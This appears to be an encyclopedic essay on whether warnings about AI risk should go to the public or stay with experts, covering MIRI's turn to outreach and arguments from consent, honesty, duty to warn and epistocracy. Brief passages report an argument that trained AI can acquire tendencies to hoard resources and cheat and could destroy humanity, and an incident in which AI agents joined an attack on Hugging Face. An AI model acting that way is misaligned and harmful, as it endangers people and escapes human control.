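# Public Outreach on AI Risk: Whether to Inform Citizens or Leave the Decisions to Experts

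## The question and how it arose

Public outreach on AI risk covers efforts to inform or persuade ordinary citizens about the dangers of artificial intelligence through media, books, advertising, protest or local meetings. The alternative is an inside strategy of trying to change AI policy by talking to officials, scientists and company leaders. Most people on both sides take the dangers seriously, but they disagree about who should hear about them and how much say ordinary citizens should have. Until about 2023, the field of AI safety, which works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing great harm, relied mostly on research and private persuasion. Several of its best-known organisations have since turned to public outreach.

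### What the dispute is about

The debate over public outreach usually involves three questions. The moral question is what people who know of a danger owe to those who would suffer from it. Some answer that they have a deontological duty, an obligation that holds because of what one person owes another, even when breaking it would have better results. The second question is whether voters can judge AI policy well enough to direct it or should leave it to people who know more. A system in which those who know more rule, or have more political power, is called epistocracy. The practical question is whether outreach changes what governments and companies do, and whether it changes it for the better.

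Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person may believe that citizens have a right to know and still expect a public campaign to achieve nothing. Another may want regulators to make every technical decision but also want voters to speak up, because they think regulators without public support lose to industry. Evidence on one question may also leave another open. An experiment that measures whether a message affects its readers cannot establish whether anyone had a duty to inform them.

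The phrase "AI decisions the public cannot understand" has two meanings. Here it mainly means decisions about AI policy, such as whether to license the training of very large systems or to join a treaty that halts it. It can also mean decisions that AI systems make about people, as when a bank's software refuses a loan and nobody can give the applicant a reason. The two problems overlap because specialists themselves cannot fully explain how the most advanced systems work, so on that matter their advantage over voters is smaller than an engineer's advantage in bridge design.

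Outreach can inform people by giving them facts and arguments they can check, try to persuade them of a particular conclusion, or mobilise them to act on it by writing to a representative, signing a petition or marching. Campaigns mix these three freely, but each faces different objections. If the subject is too hard for most people, that is a much stronger objection to asking them to choose between policies than to telling them that a danger may exist.

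### The claim about catastrophe

Existential risk here means the risk that superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. No such system exists. Developers train modern AI on vast numbers of problems rather than writing it line by line, and training strengthens whatever tendencies help to solve those problems, including some the developers never wanted. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, summarized the argument in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He argued that these tendencies can include hoarding resources and cheating, and that a system far more capable than people could destroy them without hating them, just by competing for the same resources.

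Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the published figures are personal judgements. Soares puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks it is above 10 per cent over the same period, according to a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, sees "zero chance", according to Exame. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the case for expecting extinction and complain that its supporters offer no standard argument to answer.

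The timing of the danger is as uncertain as its probability. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas) would arrive. The median answer was nine years, and one researcher said 52. Anyone who explains the danger to the public therefore has to do so without an agreed probability or date.

### Research first

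Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, according to MIRI's history page. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what is now called alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what humans intend. For the next two decades it wrote for people who might do the technical work. It ran workshops for researchers and an annual conference, and Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI gave rise to the online community LessWrong.

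Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes similar habits in the wider field, where researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach discussed AI risk in private for years. Participants thought that a small group of very capable people could solve the problem. They also feared, with some historical basis, that publicity might start a race to build the technology they were warning about.

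A blog post from 2017 preserves the reasoning at a time when hardly anyone contested it. Zach Freitas-Groff had asked whether work on AI safety should include public outreach, and he collected the replies in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. The predominant view, he found, was that only research was useful for the moment and that even outreach to elites should wait. His correspondents gave him these reasons:

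- Nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was no policy to ask for.
- Regulation might tie the hands of conscientious developers and leave the field to reckless ones.
- The dangers lay almost entirely in the future, which made the work comparable to work on climate change in 1900.
- On autonomous weapons, where a campaign could have had a present target, the harm was itself unclear.

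Freitas-Groff was only partly convinced. He thought that governments could already usefully encourage coordination among the main developers, and that careful, friendly outreach need not polarise anyone. Yet he too conceded that outreach directly about superintelligence might not help. Two of the replies depended on when they were made, since advocates now circulate draft treaties and bills, and few people would still say AI is at its equivalent of 1900. The worry about reckless developers applies as much as it did then, and people still raise it when they ask what China would do.

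### The burst of attention in 2023

The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, brought AI risk to a general audience. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said it was surprised by how reasonably people without technical training had responded.

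On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the technology. MIRI's *Do not accept* (2026) counts more than 700 signers.

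After that, it was hard to dismiss extinction as the worry of a few bloggers. But the sentence committed its signers to little, since it contains no probability, date or remedy, and no view on who should decide. Its signers therefore included both people who wanted an international ban and people who wanted to go on building carefully.

The issue drew politicians' attention. Later in 2023 Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive of MIRI, attended one of the United States Senate's forums on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking attendees to estimate the chance of doomsday.

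### MIRI goes to the public

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, partly out of despair and partly out of hope, and explained the change early the next year. Soares had written in December 2020 that the institute's latest research push had "largely failed", and GPT-4 was more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which left less time for anyone else to succeed. But the public conversation had gone better than they had feared. The institute now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and it described its communications work as a means to that end. It thought the plan was very unlikely to succeed but considered every alternative worse. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority.

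One member of staff, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update and argued for the inside strategy that MIRI was leaving. She thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments addressed to government science advisers, regulators and company decision makers were scarcer than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. She expected more from a scientific consensus on the risks than from regulation within the next one to three years.

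The *2024 Communications Strategy*, which followed in May, set out how the new approach would work. Policymakers remained the main audience. According to MIRI, speaking to them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, because elected officials want to please their constituents and act more readily when the public calls for action. Advisers had urged the staff to be diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. The staff declined, replying that plenty of other groups were already bargaining and compromising, and that many people in those groups agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. The communications team ruled out spending money on protests and grass-roots organising, which it did not think suited its strengths.

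The largest product of the new strategy was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, and that about seven people were working full time on communications. MIRI projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which by then included most of its governance work.

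It is harder to say whether the book achieved its purpose. Several members of Congress told the institute that it had influenced their thinking, but that report comes from an appeal for donations, which also concedes that it was too early to judge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz offers some support in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), where he credits the book with convincing Representative Greg Casar of Texas. By his account, Casar was persuaded by reading the bestseller, not by pressure from voters.

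In 2026 MIRI went further than its 2024 strategy. In June it introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and shared an announcement of a July march called Stop the AI Race. Its action page now asks visitors to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same. The march will go ahead only if that condition is met.

In November it launched an advertising campaign, *Do not accept*, with plans for cinema advertisements and outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign site is written as mock terms and conditions that AI companies have signed everyone up to, and it invites visitors to refuse them. Bourgon explained the campaign by saying that the public had never agreed to the risks. In 2024 the institute had justified outreach mainly by its likely effect on legislators, whereas the campaign is based on consent, and therefore on what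 the companies owe everyone else. Sympathisers criticised its execution. A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), objected that the advertisement never defines superintelligence or gives a reason why it would lead to extinction, so newcomers learn only that extinction would be bad.

### Positions in late 2026

By then MIRI was one of several groups seeking public support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give citizens something close to a veto. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025) lists among the signers Hinton and Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and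 Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute lists as one of its communications projects, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave all these groups a larger audience. In July about 700 AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. Within days Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for a global slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk of xAI also supported pacing, though a chief executive can favour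 a slower pace without wanting voters to set it. MIRI says over a thousand AI company employees called for a possible slowdown.

ControlAI, a campaign group, considers pacing inadequate. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), its head, Andrea Miotti, argues that developing superintelligence more slowly leads to the same outcome, and he wants governments to prohibit it while other AI development continues. The group runs a public campaign and has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

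The Center for AI Safety now seeks mass attention too. In October 2026 it backed an appeal by online video makers, with more than 300 million subscribers between them, for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its president, Devin Kim, said in the center's announcement that AI development had so far received no meaningful democratic input. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours now also addresses people who will not change careers. Its *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) urges them to tell friends and colleagues about their concerns, and to write to, call and visit their representatives.

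Not everyone agrees. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer in spring 2026 that a popular movement would take up everyone's grievances, from data centres to child safety, and eventually drop the issue of extinction. He thought the field's best assets were its credibility as a body of experts and most people's existing vague support for regulation, and that it could lose both through a clumsy campaign. He acknowledged a wide gap in understanding between insiders and everybody else, and said he had no solution to it.

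## Arguments that citizens must be told

People give four moral grounds for telling the public about AI risk: consent, honesty, the duty of professionals to warn, and the explanation that people in power owe to everyone else. MIRI's 2026 campaign appeals to consent. These grounds do not all support the same duty. A duty not to deceive forbids lying and misleading, and somebody who says nothing about AI will usually satisfy it. Public outreach would be obligatory only under a duty to inform, which requires telling people about a danger they have not asked about.

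### Consent to a shared risk

The argument from consent has three premises:

1. People have a right that others not put them at grave risk, unless they agree to the risk or it belongs to a fair system of shared risks that benefits them.
2. Companies that try to build superintelligence put everyone at grave risk.
3. Most people have not agreed to this, and they cannot judge whether the arrangement is fair to them unless somebody explains the risk.

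The conclusion is that the companies must at least explain the risk, and must stop if they have neither agreement nor a fair system.

The right in the first premise is hard to define, because almost everything people do puts others at some risk. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether imposing even a slight probability of harm violates a person's rights. If it does, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. A probability threshold could avoid this result, but Nozick observed that a tradition which condemns the theft of a penny has no natural place for thresholds. Requiring everyone's actual agreement also fails because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out, every resident could then veto every driver, and society would come to a standstill.

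In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that people may expose someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh it, because this lets one person endanger another for a third person's gain. Requiring each risk to bring a net benefit to everyone it endangers is too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car journey. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers may endanger one another if each is better off in a town with cars. The exchange can also be indirect, as when someone lives beside a factory whose product she never buys, but buys the product of another factory that pollutes somebody else's neighbourhood. Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, because these exchanges could still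 leave all the dangerous work to a lower class whose members are only marginally better off than they would be outside society.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary. Under it, a company would have to justify exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, to a risk. In ordinary risk analysis, the company would instead show that the total benefits exceed the total risks.

AI development resembles driving in that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its makers along with everyone else. But most adults can drive, while only a few companies can train the largest AI systems, and their owners receive much more of the profit than Ms Smith does. A defender of the companies could answer that new medicines and cheaper goods would eventually reach her too. That might make the system fair, but she can't judge whether it does without knowing about the risk. Hansson's rule gives her a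 right to demand a fair share of the advantages. Although it contains no explicit duty to inform, she can hardly demand compensation for a risk she has never heard of.

Other philosophers would repair the first premise by reconsidering what a risk is. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, keeps the right but separates how probable a harm is from how normal it would be (roughly, whether it would need a special explanation if it happened). If normality is what matters, people could argue less about percentages and more about whether the technology's ordinary operation would lead to disaster.

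A stricter version of the consent argument starts from the fact that specialists cannot fully explain how advanced AI systems work. People can consent only to what they understand. Nobody understands what a superintelligence would do, so nobody can consent to one, however well informed they are. If this is right, outreach would not be enough, and companies would have to stop building one until somebody did understand.

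People sometimes consent to unknown risks. A volunteer in the first trial of a drug can agree to take it without knowing its effects, as long as the doctors tell her that they don't know them either. Citizens could accept a gamble on AI in the same way, so any honest account of the risk should include the limits of expert understanding. The comparison is weaker on refusal, because the volunteer can stay out of the trial, but no company can build a dangerous superintelligence that endangers only the people who agreed to it. A vote would not solve this, since the outvoted minority, children and people not yet born would still bear the risk. Patients also accept or refuse a finished proposal, whereas citizens may want to help shape the alternatives.

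### What a one per cent risk would mean

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company states publicly which dangerous capabilities would require it to add protections or pause. He believed that very good policies might reduce the risk by a factor of ten. Yet in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he thought it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction are not acting responsibly.

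If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and 8.2 billion people are alive, the expected number of deaths is 82 million, and each person's risk of being killed is 1 in 100. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a limit of concern, the level below which a lethal risk needs little attention, are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. He had difficulty finding proposals above 1 in 10,000. These figures are proposals, not any particular regulator's legal limit, and Hansson stresses that they describe what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable.

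Because everyone would die together, each person's risk is the same as the chance of extinction. This makes it easy to see what happens if the 1 per cent is wrong:

| Assumed chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Individual risk as a multiple of a 1 in 100,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 10,000 |
| 1% | 82 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 1 |

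Even a risk estimate a hundred times smaller than 1 per cent would be ten times the more lenient of the two common limits.

The total of 82 million deaths is less useful than it looks because it averages two outcomes, no deaths and 8.2 billion deaths, and is far from both. Expected deaths are a good guide when there are many events. Hansson gives the example of a seat belt rule that lowers expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, which means about 100 more people will actually survive each year. He argues that this reasoning fails for unique events such as a nuclear war, which nothing can average out. The individual risk of 1 in 100 suits the consent argument better, because that argument concerns what companies may do to each person.

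Both figures are meaningful only if the risk can be expressed as a single probability, and nobody has measured one. The example leaves out the lives that AI might save and any permanent loss of human control that kills nobody. It also attributes the whole risk to the companies together, although if one company stopped, another might take its place. Hansson discusses risks over a lifetime, so the comparison is fair if the 1 per cent covers the coming decades. Comparing the 1 per cent with an annual limit would require dividing it by the number of years.

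### Honesty

People who worry about AI often accuse one another of hiding what they think. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made the charge in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, which Alfour signed only as "Gabe". Their argument goes like this:

1. Hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, and lying about grave matters is wrong.
2. Many people in AI safety believe that in a saner world progress toward artificial general intelligence would already have stopped, but they publicly put their energy into milder measures.
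3. Politicians and journalists therefore think the field is content for development to continue.

These people should therefore state their real view in public. Leahy and Alfour wrote that others had repeatedly told them they were a minority voice because colleagues who agreed in private would not say so publicly. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence".

Christiano denied ever hiding his views. In a post written the week before but published at almost the same time, he said that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. He also gave reasons for not campaigning for a pause. He thought a global pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause in the West alone, he argued, might drive development to places with weaker rules, and developers could catch up quickly afterwards if chip production continued.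 He judged the current risk low enough that a company with a good plan for detecting and responding to danger could defensibly continue.

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, another supporter of these policies, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 per cent. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in the company through her.

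These replies weaken the second premise, at least for Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour named. He was not hiding a belief that campaigning for an immediate halt was right when he supported company policies. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay also objected to their definition, arguing that most people would call the behaviour misleading but not a lie. He added that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she does not hide her preference.

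Leahy and Alfour's argument is stronger on how audiences understand things. A reader of Christiano's post wanted its sentence about a global pause publicized as widely as possible, arguing that the public would take the phrase "responsible scaling policy" to mean that going ahead was safe. Another disagreed, comparing this to making climate scientists endorse the end of capitalism because it would solve the problem in theory. A third pointed out that a document can state both what would solve the problem and which policy its author thinks most likely to work. That seems the fairest standard of the three, because it requires one extra sentence and leaves people free to support compromises.

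Leahy and Alfour go further and treat honesty as a deontological duty, which a person should keep even if she thinks it increases the chance of doom. But they also argue that honesty has better results, because deception spreads through an organisation and drives away allies. An absolute duty would not need that support, and it is hard to defend one that holds even when a lie would save everybody. The case for honesty is much stronger in ordinary situations, where nobody can tell in advance whether candour or tact will do more good.

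*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a conversation about the essay between LessWrong users habryka and OliviaJ, shows how hard it can be to tell silence from deception. Both took candour seriously, but OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, had become more sympathetic to people working with government, though she had once shared Leahy and Alfour's anger. She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after that person raised extinction. She also found the subject slow to explain, so she was tempted to mention it briefly and move on to terrorists and foreign adversaries. She did not think this was lying, but admitted that it gave people a distorted idea of what worried her. She thought that people who talk about balancing innovation and safety, even accurately, do not sound as if they fear that everybody may die.

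habryka had little objection to people who avoid a long explanation, and much more to people who conceal their beliefs or connections. He cited Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. At a Senate hearing, Matheny answered "I don't know" to a question about catastrophic AI risk, then recommended outside testing and oversight of computing supplies. habryka considered the answer evasive. It is also the right answer from someone who does not know, and listeners cannot tell the two apart. His practical worry was that the public might one day discover a well-connected group that had hidden its motives while gaining influence in government, and that its members would then find it very hard to regain trust.

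*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* asks people to do more than avoid lying. Soares urges them to say what they believe "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. By courage he means naming the central problem plainly, which he says people can do politely. In his view, someone who thinks superintelligence is the listener's most likely cause of death should say so, rather than talk about terrorists with bioweapons because that is easier to discuss. He also objects when people who believe the danger is substantial argue that even a very small chance deserves attention. He would therefore object to the 1 per cent example above if the speaker gave that figure as her own but believed the true figure was much higher.

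Soares argues largely from results. He describes a dinner at which the other guests would say only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The elected official they were talking to replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping people out, and that it could start within three years. Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped draft it thought a milder bill might have survived. Soares thought asking for annual reports had made talk of extinction seem insincere. He concedes that he and his friend both read the outcome as support for what they already believed.

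One reader of Soares's essay disagreed with his forecast but accepted part of his advice. The reader wrote that people can say plainly that a real threat exists and that society should do more about it, without claiming that superintelligence would kill everyone. The reader was not convinced that people should always volunteer their concerns. A second reader objected to treating a contested belief as obvious, because listeners then feel less free to ask why. Soares agreed that people should not pretend a belief is obvious to them when it isn't.

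Honesty therefore requires people to tell the truth when they discuss AI, and not to stay silent in order to mislead. A researcher who studies AI quietly and answers questions truthfully has broken no duty of honesty, so the claim that she must also address the public needs another argument.

### The duty to warn

One argument is that professionals who discover that their work seriously endangers people must tell those people. Some AI developers believe that their work seriously endangers everyone, so by this argument they must tell everyone, even if nobody asks.

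People who argue that citizens must be told about AI risk usually take medicine as their model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, trust in the doctor's judgement gave way during the twentieth century to the doctrine that patients should be in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, called the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". A doctor must now tell a patient about a serious danger even if she thinks knowing about it would lead him to make a worse choice.

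Informed consent is harder to apply to AI than to medicine because developers know less about the risk of extinction than doctors know about side effects. Doctors have records of earlier patients, while AI developers rely on theories, experiments on weaker systems and their own judgement. But professionals often have to act without proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Grounding the aircraft unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake than flying with a broken engine, so suspicion is enough to justify delaying the flight. Telling the passengers is less disruptive than grounding the aircraft, so it should require no more evidence.

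A good outcome would not excuse silence either. Hansson imagines an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced although it has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a heavy load. The bridge holds, but most people would still say she acted wrongly. By the same reasoning, a company could not justify hiding a grave risk by pointing out afterwards that nobody died.

Warning people in time is harder with AI than with most products. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts that engineers crash-tested air bags with dummies of many sizes before the bags became common around 1990. The bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers improved them by studying real accidents. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, nobody would be left to study the failure and improve the system. Developers therefore have to warn people before the evidence is complete for the warning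 to be useful.

The medical comparison is less convincing about the purpose of a warning. A citizen who hears about superintelligence cannot refuse it for herself, the way a patient who hears of a side effect can refuse the treatment. She can vote, write to a representative or change her plans, as Soares has done with his retirement savings. For most people, the value of a warning will therefore depend on whether they can act on it politically.

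Plato also compared politics to medicine, but he did so to argue against democracy. He argued that people who want government must go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man must go to a physician. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it is now common to reject both his politics and his medical ethics. Modern medicine gives a patient, because the body is his, a veto over experts who know much more than he does. This reason does not transfer easily to a decision that affects 8.2 billion people at once.

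### Explanation and democratic authority

A fourth argument concerns power and would apply even if nobody feared extinction. The philosopher Seth Lazar develops it in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). His reasoning, put step by step, is this:

1. People who exercise power over others need legitimacy and authority.
2. Authority depends partly on publicity, meaning that those subject to it know, or reasonably believe, that it is proper.
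3. They can know this only if those with power can explain their decisions.

Lazar therefore argues that those with power owe explanations to the democratic community as a whole. They must in general be able to give the community explanations, or the materials from which it can construct them, but they need not explain every decision to every individual. This duty is less demanding than medical consent because no individual gets a veto, but it is also more demanding because telling a rejected loan applicant why she was rejected would not fulfil it.

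Lazar writes about the use of computers to govern people. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his view, governing means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which institutions work. Government agencies do this when they use software in administration, and so do private companies when they police online speech. Those who deploy such systems must be able to show that the training data are appropriate and that the decisions are correct and made for the right reasons.

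Lazar's argument extends to AI development only if deciding what risks everyone must bear is a form of governing. This is not obvious, since a factory that pollutes a river harms the people downstream without making rules for them. Some people will find the premise natural, because a choice made by a few executives could affect citizens more than most laws do. Others will say that the executives owe citizens safety and compensation for harm, but that the duty to explain belongs to governments.

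Government officials exercise public authority when they allow the training of a very large AI system or leave that decision to the companies. If they rely on a private estimate of the danger, citizens have a claim to know what the estimate is and why the officials thought the risk worth taking.

### Who owes what

Everyone who speaks about AI, including campaigners who want a ban, has a duty not to deceive, while the duty to inform depends more on what a person does.

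The duty to inform citizens is heaviest for the companies, which create the risk, profit from it, and know things about their systems that outsiders do not. Ms Smith could not judge the bargain from the one-sentence statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in 2023. She would need to know at least what the developers think may go wrong, how sure they are, and what would make them stop. Christiano defended published scaling policies partly on these grounds, since a concrete commitment, unlike a vague promise of safety, gives outsiders something to criticise.

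Governments owe citizens more information about government decisions than about how AI systems work. Because governments can also compel companies to disclose information the companies would rather keep private, they are responsible for some of what citizens never learn.

Some researchers have a stronger duty to inform the public than others. Someone inside a company who has seen evidence of a danger that the public cannot see is in much the same position as the engineer with the weak bridge. An independent scientist who knows only what is already in print has a weaker duty, and may reasonably leave public speaking to others. Her duty grows if politicians rely on her advice or a company uses her name to reassure people. None of this obliges an organisation such as MIRI to buy advertisements, though there is reason to admire campaigners who choose to inform the public because the people with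 the stronger duty have not.

### Disputed odds and dangerous details

Expert estimates of the risk, such as Huang's and Hubinger's, are far apart, and citizens can understand that disagreement and have reason to know about it. This answers the most common objection, that nobody can have a duty to announce a danger whose probability experts dispute. Hansson points out that for people outside a field, the possibility that its experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk, and that people can be rational without treating experts as infallible. The objection does succeed against campaigns that present one person's probability as settled, though someone who sincerely believes the risk is zero deceives nobody by saying so. Karnofsky's range of 10 to 90 per cent is less memorable than a single number, but it gives a much better idea of how little he thought anyone knew.

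A duty to inform citizens is compatible with keeping dangerous methods secret. A company that discovers its model can help to make a pathogen should not reveal the method, but it can still tell people that the model has this ability. Warnings that do harm by attracting interest in the technology are a harder case. OliviaJ opposed asking colleagues to avoid the media for fear of embarrassment, but leaned towards silence where talk might lead a government to speed up AI development. Her exception would have applied often when few officials had heard of the subject, but it applies much less now that companies advertise the power of their systems and governments compete over them.

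A duty to inform citizens also leaves open who should decide, so a specialist agency could still set the rules. Doctors must both inform patients and respect their refusals, but these are separate requirements, and only the first is easy to apply to a whole population. Lazar's argument comes closest to linking the two, because there is little point in explaining power to people who cannot challenge it. But elections and courts might give them enough means to do so, without a referendum on every training run. Only the strictest version of the consent argument rules out leaving the decision to experts. If nobody may impose this risk without the agreement of those who bear it, experts have no more right than the companies to accept it on everyone's behalf.

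## Arguments for leaving the decisions to experts

People who would leave AI policy to experts rely on three claims that are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that small groups of officials, executives and scientists decide such policy whatever the public thinks. The competence claim is that these groups should decide it, because voters cannot judge the issues. The protective claim is that people can be safe from a danger they do not understand, as airline passengers are.

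If the descriptive claim is true, public outreach wastes money. The competence claim implies that outreach does the most harm when it succeeds. Someone who makes the protective claim need not think voters are incompetent, only that voters' safety does not depend on their own judgement. A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. For example, many people believe that small groups hold power and think it is wrong that they do.

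### Who decides at present

In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Guterres meant this as a warning, but supporters of the inside strategy can accept his description and conclude that someone should talk to those corporations and individuals. The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* points out that most of the concrete AI policies adopted by the time it was written, such as an American executive order and export controls, seemed to have come about without any influence from voters.

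Political scientists test the claim that small groups decide policy by comparing what voters want with what lawmakers do. Even if the claim is true, it does not follow that small groups should decide. Outreach could still have an effect, since officials who act without popular demand may still be trying to avoid public anger. People who believe the claim can also make it true by not informing voters, who have no influence over a decision they never hear about.

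### Whether voters can judge

In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the public lacks the competence to direct government. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he wrote that people respond to pictures in their heads of a world too large to know at first hand, and he wanted trained investigators to supply officials with facts. *The Phantom Public* (1925), a bleaker book, argues that nobody, Lippmann included, could live up to the ideal of a citizen with a sound opinion on every public question. He proposed that insiders run affairs and that the public step in only during a crisis, to support or remove them, judging by rough signs such as whether they had kept to settled rules.

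AI policy seems to suit the argument for leaving decisions to experts. The subject is technical and changes every few months, and voters with jobs and families have little time to follow it. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) observes that people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to know a lot about it. That is one commentator's impression, and there are anecdotes on the other side. Barrett (2026) reports in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that at a congresswoman's coffee morning in suburban New Jersey, his neighbours asked her about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. Trials in which ordinary people study the subject before giving an opinion are better evidence than either.

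The philosopher Jason Brennan turned the competence claim into an argument for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). In outline:

1. Governments enforce political decisions on people who cannot opt out, and bad decisions can ruin lives.
2. People therefore have a right to competent decisions made in good faith, just as a defendant has a right to a jury that attends to the evidence.
3. Many voters know little about politics and reason about it like sports fans. They have little reason to improve, because a single vote almost never changes the result.
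4. If some form of epistocracy would decide more competently, equal voting rights for everyone are unjust.

Brennan discusses several forms of epistocracy, including extra votes for people who pass a test and a council of experts with a veto. In a version he has since favoured, everyone votes and takes a factual quiz, and statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks. His conclusion is conditional, and it does not imply that any existing group of experts has a right to take over.

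The second premise creates a problem for AI companies. If people have a right to competent decisions about their lives, executives must respect that right as well as voters. And if nobody can yet decide competently whether to build a superintelligence, Brennan's principle is a reason not to take the risk, and it does not entitle experts to take it.

John Dewey, the American philosopher, answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but thought that experts could not work out on their own what needed doing. In his comparison, the person who wears a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He also argued that experts who lose touch with everyone else become a class with private interests. He thought citizens must be able to judge how the results of research bear on their common concerns, even if they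 don't do the research themselves, so someone has to tell them the results.

Dewey's comparison works well for lost jobs, fraud or chatbots that harm children, where the people affected know things that engineers don't, but badly for extinction, which nobody can experience in advance. His point about experts' private interests is stronger in the case of extinction.

### Crowds, experts and shared mistakes

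Mathematicians have studied the reliability of majority votes since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. It applies to a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

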